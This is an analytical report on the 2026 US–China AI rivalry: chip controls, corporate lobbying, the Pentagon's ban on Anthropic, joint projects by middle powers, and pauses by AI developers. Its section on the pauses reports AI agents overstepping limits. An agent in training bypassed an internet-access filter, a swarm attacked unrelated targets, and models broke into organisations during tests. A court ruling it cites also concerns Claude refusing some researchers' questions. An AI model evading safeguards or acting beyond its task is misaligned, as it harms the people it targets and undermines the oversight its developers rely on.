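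Companies also used China to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic told the White House in March 2025 that strict chip controls on China were essential, while Nvidia called the controls "misguided" and said that America wins by sharing its technology. Triolo quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warning in 2017 that a race with China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". By 2025 Amodei was arguing for stronger measures to keep China behind. A critic can see this as proof that people use the China argument to serve their own interests, but Amodei may have changed his mind because the technology improved and Chinese companies began to catch up.

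The lobbying research shows that companies used the China argument and often got what they wanted, but not that the argument caused their success. In 2021, the National Security Commission on AI, led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, recommended a fivefold increase in Pentagon AI spending and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration imposed such controls a year later, and officials with ties to the commission and like-minded think tanks worked on them. Those officials might have chosen the same policy without industry's help. A better test would be whether similar bills failed more often when companies mentioned China in opposing them.

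Rendall and colleagues compare the AI companies to earlier groups that had privileged information, a narrow interest in competitive policies, and a habit of exaggerating foreign threats. The comparison is a reason to check the companies' claims, but those claims could still be true. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who urged the United States to race, started a fund that now manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mostly in energy companies, chips and data centres. His profits are not evidence about China's plans. Critics of the race have interests too. Transformer discloses that its main funder, the foundation once called Open Philanthropy, also funded some of the think tanks that shaped Biden's policy.

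### The case that China is racing

The chief executives of the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. If private companies are doing the racing, its absence from China's AI Plus plan is weak evidence against a race. Trump's plan also puts the spread of American technology first and leaves the pursuit of AGI mostly to companies.

Transformer replies that these companies spend far less than American ones. It compares the roughly $2 billion that Z.ai has raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone invested in OpenAI. But Z.ai is a small company, and Alibaba is a fairer comparison. Its planned $53 billion over three years is less than $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI in 2025, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. That gap is still large, but it is a poor measure of ambition, because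 Chinese companies cannot freely buy the best chips and would have to spend less even if they wanted AGI as much as OpenAI does.

Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as racing "along other axes of progress" because of the limits on them as well as Beijing's policy. Kyle Chan of Brookings identifies these axes as efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says it would make no sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on compute and AGI when they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. These arguments explain present behaviour well, but they imply that a Chinese company with more chips might behave differently.

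The Chinese state supports the AI industry on a large scale. Jin and colleagues describe a broad national effort combining industrial policy, leading technology companies, a large scientific workforce and a huge domestic market. Bank of China has announced 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) of AI investment, roughly three times as much as the government's latest chip fund. UTS reports that, by official tallies, China has the world's second-largest stock of installed compute. This investment suggests that Beijing takes AI seriously, but not which goal it puts first, because the same money and data centres could support AI in factories or a race to AGI.

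China's chip procurement is more revealing, but it does not fit a race to AGI very well. A government that thought AGI was a few years away and would decide everything should have taken every H200 it could get. Beijing instead favoured weaker Chinese chips, accepting slower progress now for more independence later. That choice makes sense for a country that expects a long rivalry, or that thinks Washington would cut off the chips when they mattered most.

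Chinese officials have shown more interest in powerful AI since 2025. Rendall and colleagues, who doubt that China is racing, acknowledge an NBC News report of October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Five months later, the five-year plan included a promise to explore general AI. According to the Associated Press's *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026), Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned in September 2026 that hostile forces could use AI to threaten China's political system and exploit flaws in its software. He named Claude and GPT as examples. A security minister who sees American models as possible weapons has a reason to want Chinese models that are at least as good, even if economic planners would accept cheaper ones.

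Triolo argues that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian, with few or no military links. C4ADS traced restricted Nvidia chips to institutions with defence ties. There were far too few chips to train a frontier model, but they show military interest in American AI hardware.

The hardest argument to answer is that a government can rewrite its plan in a month, but chip factories and power stations take years to build. An American defence planner might therefore ignore what Beijing wants today and ask what it could do in 2028 with the compute it is installing now. The American goal changed with the administration, which supports this worry. China's leaders could likewise lose interest in AI Plus if an American company came close to superintelligence, or if Chinese researchers found a cheaper way to build it.

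This argument has two weaknesses. First, capacity is at least partly visible, so the United States would probably have some warning if China began to build much larger clusters. Second, if Washington should judge China by its capacity, Beijing should judge the United States the same way, and the United States has many times as much compute. Each side could then justify going faster without any evidence that the other wanted to race. Triolo believes this is already happening and calls the arms race a "self-fulfilling prophecy". He thinks officials in Beijing know that Americans talk of a decisive advantage but have probably not thought through what follows from it.

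One account from Shanghai suggests how race talk can affect Chinese policy. Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, was at the World AI Conference there when the Trump administration released its Action Plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single remark, but it comes from someone in a position to know, and it describes the danger Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had warned of eight years earlier.

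Suspicion now extends to American calls for restraint. In September 2026 the Global Times quoted Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, as saying that American companies wanted to slow China down because their own lead was shrinking. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," he said. The Global Times is a state newspaper that chooses its experts carefully, but Amodei made the accusation easier to make by also calling for tighter chip controls on China in his essay on pacing.

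### What surveys can and cannot show

Polls show that many Americans are uneasy about AI. *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, an October 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams, cites several of these polls but doesn't give their sample sizes or exact questions.

| Pollster | When | Finding among Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Pew | March 2026 | 50% are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life |
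| Gallup | Spring 2026 | 71% oppose local construction of AI data centres |
| Harris | May 2026 | 80% want the government to fund programmes that help workers change jobs |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Autumn 2026 | Three in four think AI companies do too little to prevent serious harm |

Common Dreams concludes that companies and officials use the threat of China to justify an unpopular programme. The polls are consistent with that, but none of these findings concerns China. Someone can oppose a nearby data centre and still want the United States to stay ahead. The results also don't directly measure support for slowing down, because a person who thinks companies do too little to prevent harm may want stricter testing at the same speed.

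Surveys of AI researchers give more evidence on two beliefs that drive race models, the value of the prize and the chance of disaster. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 leading experts, who gave AI a 50 per cent chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. More than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would then become over ten times faster within five years. Forty per cent saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI systems would emerge by 2043. Experts with these views could reasonably support either racing or restraint, and the survey predates models that have since changed many people's expectations.

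All the polls in the table were of Americans, so they do not show what people in China or in third countries think. Interviews with Chinese scientists and officials fill part of the gap, but journalists and state newspapers choose whom to quote, so the quotations do not show how common a view is. The Austrian institute's report gives the judgement of a few analysts and does not measure European opinion.

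A useful survey would put the same questions to people in the United States, China and several other countries. It would have to ask separately whether their country should slow AI development alone and whether it should if the other side slowed down too. Many people might accept a pause by both sides but reject one by their country alone, and a single question about "slowing down" would hide the difference. In China, pollsters would also have to allow for people's reluctance to contradict official policy to a stranger.

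## Whether companies or national blocs are the competitors

Official plans describe a contest between countries, but companies build the models and the chips. Whether a country and its companies compete as one bloc depends on whether anyone can direct them, whether they share resources such as compute, and whether they gain and lose together. A government that can only stop its companies from helping a rival has much less control than one that can make them work towards a common goal.

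### American companies with different interests

American developers train their models separately and keep their best methods from one another. They have begun to share information about distillation, which threatens all of them. But Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, told the White House about the flaw in Fable's safeguards, and the order that followed took Anthropic's best models off the market.

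Nvidia's interests differ from the developers' because it can sell chips to all of them, including those in China. Customers headquartered in China provided $7.9 billion, about 8 per cent of its revenue, in the three months to 26 July 2026, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang's Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026). Jensen Huang's lobbying helped Nvidia regain access to the Chinese market in 2025. In an interview recorded shortly before he resigned, which Business Today's *Nvidia's China dilemma* quotes, he called the American restrictions a mistake and said of the Chinese that "they're not our enemies". Anthropic wants stricter controls, which would leave its Chinese competitors with fewer chips.

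Jensen Huang resigned in November after reports that he had had an affair with Alice Huang, an executive at Megaspeed whom American intelligence suspects of working for China. The Chinese government denies this. Bonifacic (2026), in *NVIDIA Establishes Export Control Committee Following Jensen Huang Resignation*, reports that Nvidia's trade compliance staff now answer to a new committee on export controls. According to the Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026), Trump defended Huang the week he resigned, even though the administration was about to tighten the controls Huang had criticised. According to Rhodium Group, the Trump adviser David Sacks presented Huang's removal as a win for Anthropic's allies, treating a scandal about an alleged Chinese spy partly as a fight between American companies.

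### The Treasury and the Commerce Department

For months, the American government could not agree on whether to blacklist Megaspeed. Lotz (2026), in *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that his department, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative all wanted to, "but Commerce has the pen". IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer* cites people familiar with the talks, who said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had resisted because a listing could worsen trade tensions with China, and that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had left the decision to Lutnick.

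Reports differ on how much Nvidia influenced Commerce's investigation of Megaspeed. Rhodium Group cites a report that Commerce paused the investigation after Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted BIS. According to the Associated Press, a person familiar with the investigation denied that Nvidia had intervened. Lutnick's reported worry about trade would explain the delay even if Nvidia had no influence.

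The Treasury and the National Security Council then wrote the November rule on remote access themselves. Trump's own policy was no clearer. Bessent said Trump had made it plain that "China should not receive any Nvidia chips above A100s", according to Hindustan Times' *Scott Bessent blames Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department for delay*, but eleven months earlier Trump had approved sales of the much more powerful H200.

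Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said Chinese officials realised that divisions in Washington were behind the latest restrictions, and so had a reason to stay close to Trump. She advised them to negotiate with the friendlier members of his team. If she is right, China is bargaining with one part of the American government against another.

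Blocs can exist despite such divisions. Companies also leaked technology across the Cold War divide, and governments argued about how to stop them, but the two blocs were real. In 1987, for example, it emerged that a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba had sold high-tech equipment to the Soviet Union. The US Senate voted to bar Toshiba's products for at least two years, and Toshiba's chairman and president resigned within hours. The important question is whether the government can settle the argument and make companies comply. The American government settled the argument in November 2026, but only after a scandal forced it to.

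### The government against Anthropic

On 3 March 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth barred the products of Anthropic, one of America's leading AI developers, from the Pentagon's supply chain. Anthropic had insisted on keeping some contractual limits on the government's use of its models and had spoken publicly about its concerns. Hegseth labeled the company a "supply chain risk", a term governments normally apply to foreign or compromised suppliers.

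He relied on two laws. In August a federal judge in California ruled against the government under one of them and called its action "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the ban under the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, by two votes to one. Anthropic has challenged that decision.

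The appeals court, like the other court, accepted that Anthropic had no hostile intent, but it held that the Act did not require any, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The government had shown that Claude refused to answer some researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The judges found it reasonable to fear that a model might refuse during active operations and that people might die as a result. The dissenting judge thought the Act did require malice.

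The court also relied on the fact that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send it updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The same is true of every company that supplies and maintains AI for the Pentagon. An American developer that wants to limit military use therefore risks the same ban.

Three months after Hegseth called Anthropic a risk to the Pentagon, the Commerce Department decided that Anthropic's newest models were too sensitive for any foreigner to use. Both measures restricted who could use the company's products, but neither made it work for the government on the government's terms. Restricting who can use a product is a weaker power than directing what a company builds.

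### Competition and state direction in China

Chinese developers also compete with one another. In May 2024, after DeepSeek launched a very cheap model, Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and Tencent all cut their prices within weeks. Each of the large companies buys or rents its own compute, and Alibaba and DeepSeek are adopting different Chinese chips.

The distribution of chips is the best evidence that China does not compete as one team. The largest companies are thought to have stockpiles of Nvidia chips, while Moonshot, which built the strongest Chinese model of the summer, ran short of compute. If Beijing wanted above all to reach AGI first, it would have moved chips from the large companies to whichever laboratory could use them best, and there is no public sign that it has tried.

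Beijing does direct its companies in other ways, mainly by steering them away from the H200 and towards Chinese chips. Chinese developers want Nvidia chips and Nvidia wants to sell to them, which puts both at odds with their own governments' plans. ByteDance could get around both governments' policies by renting chips in Malaysia.

The Chinese state also regulates data and releases. Since 2023, companies have had to register chatbots for the Chinese public with the internet regulator before launching them. The draft export rules of October 2026 would extend regulation to model weights sent abroad, including those of some models trained on "important data", a legal category for data whose leak could harm national security.

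Outsiders know much less about conflicts inside China than about those in the United States. Anthropic can sue the Pentagon, and a Treasury secretary can criticise a colleague on television. A Chinese company that objects to an order is more likely to complain in private, so the lack of public disputes there is weak evidence of unity.

### Countries that supply and host

The United States needs other countries' help to keep advanced chips from China, and they have cooperated only partly. The Netherlands and Japan make machines that Chinese chip factories depend on. By early 2025 both countries had restricted spare parts and upgrades, but not the servicing of machines already in China, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*. Washington had made American toolmakers withdraw their engineers from advanced Chinese factories, while foreign toolmakers had to withdraw only staff with American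 passports.

The Dutch and Japanese companies argued that Chinese engineers already knew the machines and would quickly take over the work. They said leaving would speed up China's independence and stop them seeing inside its factories. This is a serious argument, but the companies also have servicing income to protect. American officials thought Chinese factories would struggle to raise their output without the companies' engineers.

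Huawei's AI chips depended on high-bandwidth memory from South Korea. The US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of this memory to China in December 2024, but news of the plan came out six months earlier, which gave Huawei time to stockpile. In the same round of controls, the Biden administration exempted partners such as Germany from some restrictions, while South Korea and Singapore would first have to align their own rules with American ones to qualify. Washington also left the Chinese memory maker CXMT off the Entity List at the request of partner governments.

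Taiwan has received better treatment because its factories make most of the restricted chips. The November rule requires foreign chip factories to get a licence before delivering certain advanced chips for designers that lack approved or authorised status. Holland & Knight notes that Taiwanese companies can become authorised in the same way as companies from close American allies, but Israeli companies cannot. Israel is a close security partner of the United States, so political friendship does not determine a country's place in this system.

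Malaysia and Singapore have gained most from serving both sides, by hosting American chips and Chinese tenants. Both governments apply their own law, and neither has taken on enforcing America's. Malaysia's trade minister said on 10 November that his ministry had not investigated Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary and had received no evidence that it had broken Malaysian law. Singapore's police are investigating Megaspeed. They said Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but does not condone companies deliberately using Singapore to evade them.

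Washington is now making that position harder to maintain. BIS may downgrade the export control status of a country that tolerates evasion, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). It can also add countries to the five that already need licences, as the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Because American-owned buyers are exempt, an American cloud company in Johor can import chips without a licence, while its Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. Malaysia may keep its data centres, but American companies are likely to own more of them.

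The Gulf states have accepted American terms more openly. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates agreed to host a large AI campus with American companies. It now needs a licence for advanced chips unless the US government has already approved every organisation in the transaction. Saudi Arabia is investing heavily in power generation for AI.

Europe is mainly a customer for American AI technology. The Biden administration's worldwide licensing scheme, which never took effect in practice, would have split the European Union's single market by putting some members in the top tier and others in the middle one. *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Frazier, 2025) distinguishes "strong" AI sovereignty, in which every part of a country's AI comes from home, from a "weak" kind that leaves some of it to trusted allies. France supports its own developer, Mistral, but still relies on American chips. The American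 bloc therefore rests partly on shared interests and partly on American law, which applies to American technology even abroad.

### A joint frontier project for the middle powers

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a group of countries build frontier models together. It calls the likely members "AI bridge powers", countries with good researchers, data and some compute but too little to stay at the frontier alone. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the plan in November 2025, and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio is one of its 29 authors.

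For now, if such countries adopt American or Chinese models, the supplier can cut them off, raise prices or copy their data, and if they avoid those models, they may fall behind economically and militarily. Abecassis and colleagues think open-weight models offer only partial relief, because governments will probably stop the release of the most capable ones. In 2026 Washington cut off Fable, which supports their concern about suppliers, and Beijing drafted licences for the weights of its best models, which supports their prediction about open-weight releases.

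Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so countries can share that cost while each pays for the compute its own users need. The proposed partnership would have a few central sites, and members would contribute money, compute, data or staff in return for rights to the models. It would be modelled partly on the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus, but its managers could act without lengthy negotiations among governments. It would focus on new methods and reliability instead of trying to match American spending.

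Cost is the most obvious objection. Abecassis and colleagues project the following hardware and training costs for the leading developer.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| One leading computing cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

These prices cover a single run and a single cluster, but a frontier developer needs several runs and many experiments. The EU's commitments of more than €20 billion would buy about one leading cluster in 2028, but the EU plans to spread its new chips over several sites. The projections, which extend past growth rates, may also be too low. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that Dario Amodei expected training runs to cost $5–10 billion in 2026, four to nine times their own figure.

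The members would also start with little compute. Abecassis and colleagues use a count that gives the United States 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025, China 231,000 and the other six members of the G7 a combined 79,000. The count is incomplete, since Epoch AI's central estimate of China's smuggled chips alone is nearly three times the Chinese total. But the six would still have far less compute than the United States unless the count missed much more in Europe, Canada and Japan than in the United States. Five European "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 chips each would help greatly if they opened in 2027 as planned.

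Nearly all of those chips would be American. Abecassis and colleagues admit this in their notes and say that ending the dependence would take separate investment in chipmaking. The project could free its members from American models, but Washington could still stop it from growing by refusing licences for chips, a risk that is easier to imagine after November 2026.

The best evidence Abecassis and colleagues give that a smaller budget can be enough is DeepSeek, which came close to the frontier while spending less. This evidence is weaker than it looks because DeepSeek was following American developers, and distillation probably helped it. Abecassis and colleagues themselves reject following as a long-term strategy because the gap could widen once leading models help to build their successors.

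The plan's argument about talent has a similar problem. Of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but that count includes people who left those countries decades ago. Most leading Chinese researchers in the United States stayed there, so birthplace is a poor guide to where a researcher will work next. Good pay and enough compute might persuade some researchers to move, but the project would need the compute first.

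Even a project that never reached the frontier would train researchers and give its members models they controlled. Abecassis and colleagues also argue that a partnership would have more difficulty than a single state in withholding its models from others, because its members would have different interests. Those differences could also slow its decisions. Frazier worries more broadly that state-backed AI tends to favour military uses, and a partnership justified by national security could do so too.

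### Which layers belong to blocs

Competition has become more national since 2022, especially in law. American chip rules now depend on the nationality of a company's ultimate parent, and the government also uses military contracts to discipline suppliers. Pentagon contractors may have to remove Claude from their work. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) points out that the ruling could affect other American suppliers whose limits conflict with what the government wants. Both governments have begun to supervise releases.

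Most of these measures restrict who may buy, rent or use something, and leave companies to choose what to build and how fast. Where governments have gone further, as Beijing has with purchases of chips, they have aimed more at independence from foreign suppliers than at reaching AGI faster.

| Layer | Organised mainly by | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Blocs | American law follows the chips abroad, and Beijing steers its companies towards Chinese ones |
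| Rented compute | Companies until November 2026, increasingly blocs since | Licences now depend on the nationality of the companies involved |
| Training and weights | Companies | Developers on both sides train separately, although governments may restrict what leaves the country |
| Access to models | Companies, with a government veto | Anthropic chooses its customers, but Washington has overruled it |
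| Know-how | Companies and individual researchers | Staff move between employers, and many methods are public |
| Economic gains | Companies and their customers | Users abroad keep much of the benefit, and shareholders live in many countries |

The American and Chinese governments compete most directly over the supply of compute. When deciding how quickly to train its next model, an American company has at least as much reason to watch its American rivals as to watch a Chinese one several months behind. That would change if a government moved compute from one company to another or made rivals share their model weights. As of early December 2026, neither government is known to have done either.

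## Pauses, talks and agreements under rivalry

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work for weeks at a time, and Trump and Xi Jinping met three times and discussed AI. This happened even though American politicians often say that the United States cannot slow AI development because China would carry on.

In July, employees of American AI companies signed a letter asking Washington to support the tools needed to slow AI down. According to Fortune (2026), they wanted proof that any slowdown was happening and wanted the same rules to apply to every company at the same time. Two months later, the chief executive of Anthropic made a similar case.

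### Amodei's case for slowing within the lead

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons to slow down. The first is that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mostly because AI systems were helping to build the next ones. The second is that in the July attack on Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents went after targets unrelated to their task. Amodei fears that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

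He proposes that companies take longer to make each model safe, without stopping training. Outside evaluators with the same access as employees would confirm that they had done so. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Antitrust law normally forbids competitors to agree to hold back, so he wants limited exemptions from it, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. Democratic governments would also seek agreements with authoritarian ones, although he warns that authoritarian governments could secretly break them.

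Amodei thinks that until there is an agreement with China, democracies can slow AI development only as far as the American lead allows, because Chinese projects that have not slowed would otherwise overtake them. He therefore wants the lead to be "as large as possible", and asks Washington to withhold advanced chips from China, stop smuggling and prevent unauthorised distillation, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

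He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk. But he also says, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The democracies could therefore gain a year at most on their own. Any more time would have to come from a wider lead or a deal with China.

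ChinaTalk argues that the lead would last longer than this suggests, because Chinese developers would also slow down if they had fewer American advances to follow. It considers two ways the government could slow American companies, by limiting their compute or by limiting their use of AI to automate research. The Institute for Progress estimates that each doubling of compute is equivalent to a little over three months of progress, so halving American companies' compute would leave them with about half of their measured lead.

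Alternatively, companies could keep building models but test them for longer before release. This would probably preserve the US lead, since Chinese developers would also wait longer for new models to distil. But ChinaTalk does not count this as pacing, because the models inside the companies would keep improving. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would not necessarily need an agreement with China to regulate AI. That conclusion is too optimistic if Chinese developers can make more progress independently than ChinaTalk assumes.

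### Why no lead seems large enough

Zilan Qian doubts that a bigger lead would persuade Washington to slow down. On a visit there, several people told her that stricter export controls would make the United States more comfortable with pacing. When she asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Qian infers from American policy that the answer is "the larger, the better".

She thinks people keep raising the standard because they believe China has hidden advantages, and she examines three that could help Chinese developers build better models.

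- **Talent.** Like Moonshot's founder, Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, has gone home from the United States. But most leading Chinese researchers there have stayed, and DeepSeek had only a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. Even if more researchers left, Qian thinks, it would not change progress at the frontier during a slowdown.
- **Electricity.** China's larger supply helps it run less efficient chips, but industry uses almost two-thirds of the power, and the shortage of advanced chips remains.
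- **Data.** Some people expect China's surveillance system and its control of the internet to give it more training data. But platforms such as WeChat are closed to outside crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, and Chinese companies have little reason to share data with one another, so they still pretrain largely on the same web pages as American developers.

The kind of data that matters has also changed. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training took about 5 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55 per cent by late 2026, while pretraining's share would fall from 67 to 7 per cent. Post-training needs specialised exercises and examples, and China's industry for producing them is at an early stage.

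Her argument about talent holds for a slowdown of a year or so but is weaker over a decade. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and an increasing number are staying there to work, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

Qian concludes that "but China" is mainly a psychological problem, in which people mistake Chinese plans for achievements and react to whatever confirms their fear of losing. Trump's remarks after his November meeting with Xi support her. He said the United States was leading "by a lot" but still accepted only moderate regulation, according to Frudd (2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). David Sacks, his former AI adviser, put the lead at six to nine months and said "every month counts". On that view, the United States can never give up any of its lead for safety.

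Her argument does not show that the present lead is enough. Someone who fears that recursive self-improvement will make even a short lead decisive could reasonably want a longer one. But unless supporters of a wider lead say in advance how large it must be, nobody can tell whether they would ever agree to slow down.

### Whether a wider lead would make China race

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. A Chinese government that had been content to follow might then decide it had to race. In Armstrong's model, a larger lead adds no safety if it makes the rivals proportionately more hostile.

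Legal scholar Peter Salib argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not sign a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. He therefore expects a wider US lead to hinder a deal if Washington means to keep that lead for good. He wants Washington to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual deal, but a threat helps in a negotiation only if the other side can remove it by agreeing. Amodei, by contrast, wants to keep the export controls even while the two countries coordinate on safety, which would give Beijing less to gain from agreeing.

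Anthropic predicted the opposite in an earlier paper about AI leadership in 2028. It said that safety talks with China were most likely to succeed if the United States had defended its advantage in compute. This is plausible if Beijing concludes that it cannot win and would rather limit the danger, but less so if it concludes that the United States will use any agreement to keep China behind.

The Chinese reaction to Amodei's essay was closer to what Salib expects. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times called the essay an attempt to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony" in technology. So far, though, China has responded to American controls mainly by making more of its own chips and turning down the H200, and there is no sign that it has begun a crash programme to reach AGI. There is therefore much better evidence that controls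 make China seek independence than that they make it race.

China can also retaliate through trade. It supplies rare earths for American missiles and drones, and many of the components in American data centres. In September, NDTV reported that Washington had so far held back from sanctioning Chinese companies that distil American models, and that its main difficulty was restraining China without losing those supplies. The American government may therefore be unable to widen its lead as much as Amodei asks, even if it wants to.

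### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

In August OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Both pauses followed the attack on Hugging Face.

The second pause came in September. OpenAI said that on the 20th an agent in a training run bypassed a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The company stopped that run and said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident in its new safeguards, and gave no date. It released another model, GPT-6.2, before the end of November, so the pause did not delay its products for long.

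Anthropic also suspended outside hacking tests and some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer, after its own models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and had recently paused general releases of new frontier models. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The delay let the company move people to security work and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

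The company also began waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days from every frontier developer, with an exception for safety work. The other four parts of his proposed law are risk assessments, mandatory tests that would let regulators block a model, evaluators inside each company, and capability thresholds that a model could pass only if its safety had improved to match. He says voluntary measures are not enough because a single company that ignored them could endanger the public, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

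Critics who want AI development to stop consider the 14-day wait far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He supposes that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of full recursive self-improvement and a far higher level of capability, in which case the six waits would add up to only 12 weeks.

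The real delay could be shorter still, because a company can keep doing research with its older models while it waits. METR, the non-profit that assesses Anthropic's practices, found in November that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If Anthropic worked without that help for 14 days, it would lose about seven days of progress. On the same assumption, six waits of 60 to 90 days would set it back six to nine months, which is about the size of the American lead over China. If AI were doing nearly all the research by then, the same waits would set it back 12 to 18 months, and the United States would lose its lead unless Chinese developers slowed down too.

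Others object to the strategy behind the plan. The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic races towards superintelligence to set an example of responsible behaviour, and that this encourages other companies to race as well. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, fears that the regulator would have too much power and that the big developers would write the rules to keep others out.

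No rival clearly gained from any of these pauses. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and says the last ranks first in an independent index of coding agents, but it must have begun work on them well before Anthropic put off its next model. Users' disappointment with GPT-6.2 explains OpenAI's flat autumn revenue at least as well as the September pause does. Chinese developers did not catch up either, although chip limits and better defences against distillation may have held them back. Investors also seemed unworried, and Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay.

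The pauses show that a leading developer can stop some of its work for a few weeks without obvious damage, even in a year of fierce competition. Six weeks is about a fifth of the American lead over China, which 80,000 Hours puts at six and a half months. It is a much larger share of the gap between the leading American companies, which Amodei says are rarely more than a few months apart. He called the delay "very substantial" for that reason, so Anthropic took a bigger risk of losing ground to OpenAI and Google than to China.

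The pauses are weak evidence about the effects of a longer slowdown. Each company stopped only part of its work, and OpenAI stopped after incidents that would have been embarrassing to ignore. A delay to pretraining takes months to affect the models on sale, so any harm to Anthropic would appear in 2027. No Chinese developer is known to have paused or sped up in response, so it is still unclear how China would react if the whole American industry slowed down for a year.

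### What Trump and Xi agreed

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in 2024, under the Biden administration. Trump and Xi held their first talks of 2026 in Beijing on 13–15 May, during the first visit to China by an American president in nine years. Trump told reporters on the flight home that they had discussed guardrails for AI and Nvidia's H200 chips, according to The Next Web. But CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* points out that neither government explicitly mentioned technology competition in its account of the meeting.

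The main results of the May meeting between Xi and Trump were a relationship of "strategic stability" and a Board of Trade. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the board appears to cover "non-sensitive goods", which would leave out AI and advanced chips. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), from Fudan University in China, is more hopeful and credits the meeting with making the two countries' approach to AI more pragmatic.

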